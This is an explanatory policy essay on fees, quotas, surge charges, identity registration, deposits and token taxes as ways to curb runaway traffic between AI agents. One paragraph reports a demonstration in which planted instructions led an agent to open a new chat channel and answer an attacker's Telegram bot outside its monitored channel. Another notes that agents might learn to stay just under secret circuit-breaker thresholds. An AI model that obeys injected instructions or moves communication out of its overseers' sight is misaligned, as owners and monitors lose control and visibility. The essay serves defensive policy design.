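Model providers could easily add a charge because they already bill their customers, and it would apply whichever services the agent used. But providers sell computation and may be unable to tell a message to another agent from a private draft. A charge based on computation could be high for an agent that reasons for ten minutes before sending one message, and it would miss a script that checks hotel prices every second without using a model.

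Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that if a government imposed a tax at this point, a provider could misreport how many tokens it had processed. They want the cloud companies that supply the provider's computers to check the reported figures. They consider enforcement against companies that host open models themselves an unsolved problem and suggest research into tracking advanced chips.

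A protocol is only a set of rules, so a gateway, a program that checks and routes an organisation's messages, would do the counting. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires web requests to name the operation in a header, so a gateway can count different kinds of request without reading their contents. Kong's *Rate limit A2A traffic* explains how to reject Agent2Agent messages above a limit. MuleSoft's *A2A Token Based Rate Limit Policy* counts tokens instead of messages, so packing forty offers into one message would save an operator very little. But the Agentic AI Foundation notes that Agent2Agent doesn't describe what an agent calls inside its own process.

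An agent can also leave a monitored channel without its owner's knowledge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs. Planted instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection, which it used to answer an attacker's bot on Telegram. A fee on the original channel would not have affected that conversation.

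Payment systems are harder to do without, and some can already recognise agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. But a charge on payments works like a transaction tax, so it wouldn't apply to offers that never lead to a deal.

The operator of the receiving service knows what each request costs to handle and can refuse anyone who doesn't pay, without waiting for a law or an industry agreement. But the operator has little reason to charge for harm to others and sees only its own part of a loop. If a million messages are spread evenly over 10,000 services, each receives 100, which may look like an ordinary day's traffic.

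Reid and colleagues suggest building pricing or quotas into the shared infrastructure of a marketplace whose members have agreed to common rules. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to impose such rules on everyone. They doubt that voluntary restraint would work, because an organisation that restrains its agents loses out to those that don't. In simulations they cite, language models sharing a fishery or a pasture usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

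### What to charge for

Charging for every message is the simplest rule, and an operator can't reduce the bill by spreading traffic over many accounts. But it also charges a traveller whose agent asks a single question. A free allowance would spare ordinary users. If the first 100 messages a day were free and each further one cost a cent, an agent that booked a hotel after forty messages would pay nothing, while one that sent a million in a day would pay almost $10,000.

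The allowance makes it worthwhile for one operator to split its activity across many accounts, since 10,000 accounts could send a million messages a day for free. It also fails to charge for a loop that spreads across many agents. If 10,000 agents each send 50 messages, they send half a million messages for free.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing agent economies, also sets limits for each task. By default, an agent may make up to 40 tool calls per task, and each part of a task may generate up to 120 messages. People set these limits and can change them. A per-task limit still works when a loop involves many agents, unless the loop keeps creating new tasks.

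The third option is to charge for estimated harm. For example, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee for adding redundant text to a shared database. Such a database usually converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When an agent asks a question, the database returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. If it returns ten passages and nine are copies of one summary, the agent gets two pieces of information instead of ten.

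Tomašev and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one could multiply a maximum fee of 10 cents by a passage's redundancy. A passage that is 95 percent redundant would then cost 9.5 cents, and one that is 10 percent redundant would cost 1 cent.

However, similarity is a poor guide to value. Suppose an entry says that a hotel's pool closes at nine. A correction saying that it closes at eight would be almost identical, so it would incur nearly the full fee, as would an independent confirmation. An invented claim that the hotel has a helicopter pad would incur a low fee because it would be new. Tomašev and colleagues reserve the low fee for information that is verifiable as well as new, but checking facts takes far more work than comparing lists of numbers. An agent could also pad a copied passage with irrelevant details until it looked new.

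Estimating the value of a message in a negotiation would be even harder. For example, the only important part of a hotel's tenth price update of the day may be the one digit that differs from the ninth.

A harm-based fee is most practical where the operator can measure the harm in a test. A database owner could add near-copies to a test version, measure how much worse the search results became and set the fee accordingly. A market operator has no comparable way to measure the risk that one more offer will start a crash.

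### All the time or only in a surge

A permanent fee is predictable and already applies when a loop begins, but a rate high enough for a crisis would stop most ordinary traffic. In the earlier worked example, a fee of 0.18 cents was enough to stop the loop in ordinary times, but 1.8 cents was needed when a crisis made each message worth ten times as much to its sender. Charging 1.8 cents all the time would have removed 84 percent of ordinary messages. A surge charge avoids this by staying low until activity accelerates, much as Ethereum's base fee rises only when blocks are fuller than their target.

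Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker with several levels. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. At the lowest level, it would raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on particular fast agents or parts of the market. At the highest level, it would pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, full activity would resume only once the problem had been identified through analysis and, if necessary, contained.

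With this design, a false alarm at the lowest level does little damage, so the software can react early. A full pause is much more disruptive, and someone has to decide in advance which messages are essential and can still go through. A flooded hotel's warning to its guests should get through, but every operator has a reason to call its own traffic essential.

A fee that rises during a surge can also drive out the agents that are keeping a market steady. Suppose an outage sets off a rush for server capacity. Brokers' agents offer capacity, sending 50 price updates for each sale and earning 30 cents on it before fees. A panicking buyer's agent sends two messages per purchase. At a tenth of a cent per message, a broker pays 5 cents per sale and stays. If the fee rises to 1 cent, the broker pays 50 cents per sale, loses money and leaves. The buyer pays only 2 cents per purchase and keeps buying.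 With fewer offers available, each purchase pushes the price up further.

The loss would be smaller if the brokers would have left anyway, as many automated traders did in the 2010 Flash Crash. The market could also exempt offers that stay open for a minute, which would resemble the Oslo exchange's exemptions. It should not surcharge agents merely for being fast, because the agents correcting prices may be among the fastest.

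Tomašev et al. and Reid et al. both want to keep the triggers secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below the threshold, for example by spacing out bursts of transactions. But if the triggers are secret, honest operators cannot plan for the charge, and outsiders cannot check whether the market applies it fairly. A determined operator might also discover the triggers by experimenting with cheap accounts.

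Agents that respond to the same price can create a new cycle. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier. The supplier raises its price, so they all switch to the next one, which does the same. A surge fee could have a similar effect if thousands of agents stopped when it rose and resumed together when it fell. Lowering the fee gradually, or at different times for different agents, would reduce the risk.

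### Linking agents to their owners

Accounts can far outnumber their owners. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. That is about 88 agents per person, so a limit of 100 messages an hour for each agent would let the average owner send 8,800 an hour.

Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent an unforgeable digital identifier and verify its owner's legal identity before letting the agent into the market. The rule would also cover agents created by other agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this kind of link between agent and owner with the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

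The market has to add up the traffic of all the agents that belong to one owner, because valid identifiers alone are not enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as one threat an attacker who runs a swarm of agents, each with its own valid identity.

Linking an agent to its owner can reveal a lot about the owner. Someone whose assistant contacts a clinic, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer may not want all three to know who is asking, or a registry to keep a list of those contacts. But if nobody can trace an agent, an operator who does serious harm can start again under another name.

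China has built a national system intended to keep owners traceable but anonymous to the services their agents use. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The Ministry of Public Security knows the owner's identity but not which agents the owner runs. The State Information Center, to which Shan belongs, can link an agent to a coded reference but doesn't know whose it is. A legal authority can identify the owner only by compelling both agencies. The researchers acknowledge that a state with power over both can always do this. They expected the system to launch in the third quarter of 2026.

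Hiding who owns each agent makes it harder to enforce a limit shared by all of one owner's agents. A hotel that sees a thousand apparently unrelated identifiers cannot tell that they should share one allowance. An agency that records which agents belong to which owner would have to count each owner's total use or cap the number of agents per owner. Owners could still pay other people to register agents for them. He et al. recognise that the registered owner may not be the person responsible.

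Registration also makes it harder to deploy an agent. A large company can assign staff to the paperwork, but a student testing an agent or a small foreign business may give up. Reid and colleagues point out that people who host their own agents may have nobody to issue them an identifier, since commercial platforms have no incentive to do so for agents they don't control. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that tying quotas to verified owners improves accountability but takes more work to manage. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that agents that look independent have different operators.

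### Deposits that honest operators get back

With a refundable deposit, an agent loses money only for misconduct. Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent to place money in escrow, where neither side can spend it, before accepting a high-stakes task. An independent AI overseer would examine any suspected misconduct. If it found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that cryptocurrency systems already use financial penalties to discourage misbehaviour and suggests that similar penalties could work for agents designed to be rational.

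An honest agent could then send a million useful messages without paying for each one. Deposits also make it expensive to split one identity into many if every agent needs its own deposit. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions deposits as one possible basis for telling operators apart.

The deposit has to be large if the overseer misses most offences. Suppose cheating earns $50 and the overseer catches one cheat in ten. The deposit must exceed $500 for cheating to lose money on average. If the overseer also wrongly takes the deposit of one honest agent in a hundred, honest agents lose an average of $5 each. Tying up $500 costs a further $25 a year if the money could have earned 5 percent elsewhere. An operator with 1,000 agents would need $500,000 for deposits, which could exclude small companies with a good reason to run many agents.

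Deposits are a poor remedy for runaway loops, because a loop can form without anyone misbehaving, as in the Flash Crash. If an overseer confiscated an agent's deposit just because the agent took part in a loop, its operator would pay for an outcome they could not have foreseen. Deposits are better suited to fraud and deliberate flooding, where someone can identify an offender.

### Who would bear the cost?

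Rich operators can afford a fee more easily, but they still have a reason to avoid messages that cost more than they are worth. A company would lose money by spending $1,000 on offers to save $500. Having a large deal to negotiate is a bigger advantage than being rich. At a tenth of a cent per message, a negotiation of 5,000 messages costs $5. That is trivial for a hotel chain arranging a $100,000 contract, but it is a quarter of what a traveller would save by getting $20 off a room.

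Fees could reduce the inequality that Tomašev and colleagues expect from high-frequency negotiation. If a fee ended a negotiation after ten rounds instead of ten thousand, the stronger assistant would have fewer chances to use its advantage. But the stronger assistant might need fewer messages to get the same deal, so the fee could also favour it.

Careful agents may pay more than careless ones if each message carries a fee. Suppose a careless agent books a hotel after ten messages, while a careful one sends forty because it checks the hotel's identity, confirms the cancellation terms and compares the answer with another source. At a tenth of a cent per message, the extra messages cost 3 cents per booking, or $3,000 for a company that makes 100,000 bookings. Safety checks also take time and computation, and *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that agents without such checks could undercut safer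 ones.

A market could exempt messages to approved checking services from the friction cost, although operators might then route ordinary traffic through those services. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge higher prices. A market could also charge certified agents a lower fee. This would favour companies that could afford certification, so the savings would have to go to agents that actually behaved more safely.

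Returning the revenue would ease the burden on light users. Suppose 990 owners each send 1,000 messages and ten owners each send a million. A fee of a tenth of a cent per message raises $10,990. If the market shares this equally among the 1,000 owners, each receives $10.99. A light user pays $1 and ends up $9.99 ahead, while a heavy user pays $1,000 and loses about $989. An extra message still costs its sender almost the full fee, because the sender gets back only a thousandth of it.

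An equal rebate gives people a reason to invent fake owners, so it requires reliable identities. Returning money in proportion to messages would avoid this but would cancel the fee. The market could instead give the money to recipients, which would compensate a hotel for answering enquiries, but the hotel might then drag out negotiations to collect more fees. Destroying the money, as Ethereum does with its base fee, removes that temptation but leaves nothing to compensate light users.

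### Token taxes have a different purpose

In 2026, several politicians and researchers proposed taxes on AI tokens. These taxes resemble a friction cost, but they are mainly meant to deal with AI's economic effects. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax among options for raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and making data centres pay the costs they impose on communities.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 6 August 2026, would tax large AI companies to create jobs. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever gave the higher figure (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue when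 unemployment is 5 percent or lower. The rates would rise with unemployment. The bill has been referred to committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

Such rates would do little to slow agents down. Reading a 500-word message and writing a 150-word reply costs about half a cent at the prices given earlier. If the AI company passed on a 3 percent tax in full, that cost would rise by 0.015 cents. In the worked example, it takes 0.18 cents, twelve times as much, to stop the loop in ordinary times.

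Token taxes may also leave out much of the traffic between agents. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt use by one business serving another. Korinek (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, similarly distinguishes final AI services from productive investment. Exempting business use avoids discouraging production, but it would also exempt a hotel's agent negotiating with a booking company's agent. Under the House bill, a company that runs an open model itself would pay only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so a spammer with its own computers might owe nothing.

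Tokens are also hard to define, as an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* points out. The same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. In interview remarks reposted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher of two values would stop companies from gaming the definition.

Success also means something different for a fee meant to prevent messages than for a tax meant to raise money. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains that a tax raises less revenue if it sharply reduces AI use, and probably does little to slow AI down if it raises a lot. A friction cost that worked perfectly against spam would collect nothing from spammers. A government that came to depend on the revenue would have a reason to keep the fee low enough for the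 traffic to continue.

### Did anyone require friction costs by late 2026?

By late 2026, no known law, technical standard or major agent protocol required a fee for each interaction between AI agents. Reid and colleagues suggest pricing, quotas and throttling, but their report does not commit the Australian government to adopting them. The limits that Kong and MuleSoft describe are optional settings, and Kong's applies to each internet address separately unless the organisation also makes senders prove who they are.

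Some older rules restrict agents in particular settings. For example, an AI agent that trades through a member of a European exchange must stay within the exchange's limit on orders per second, like any other trading program.
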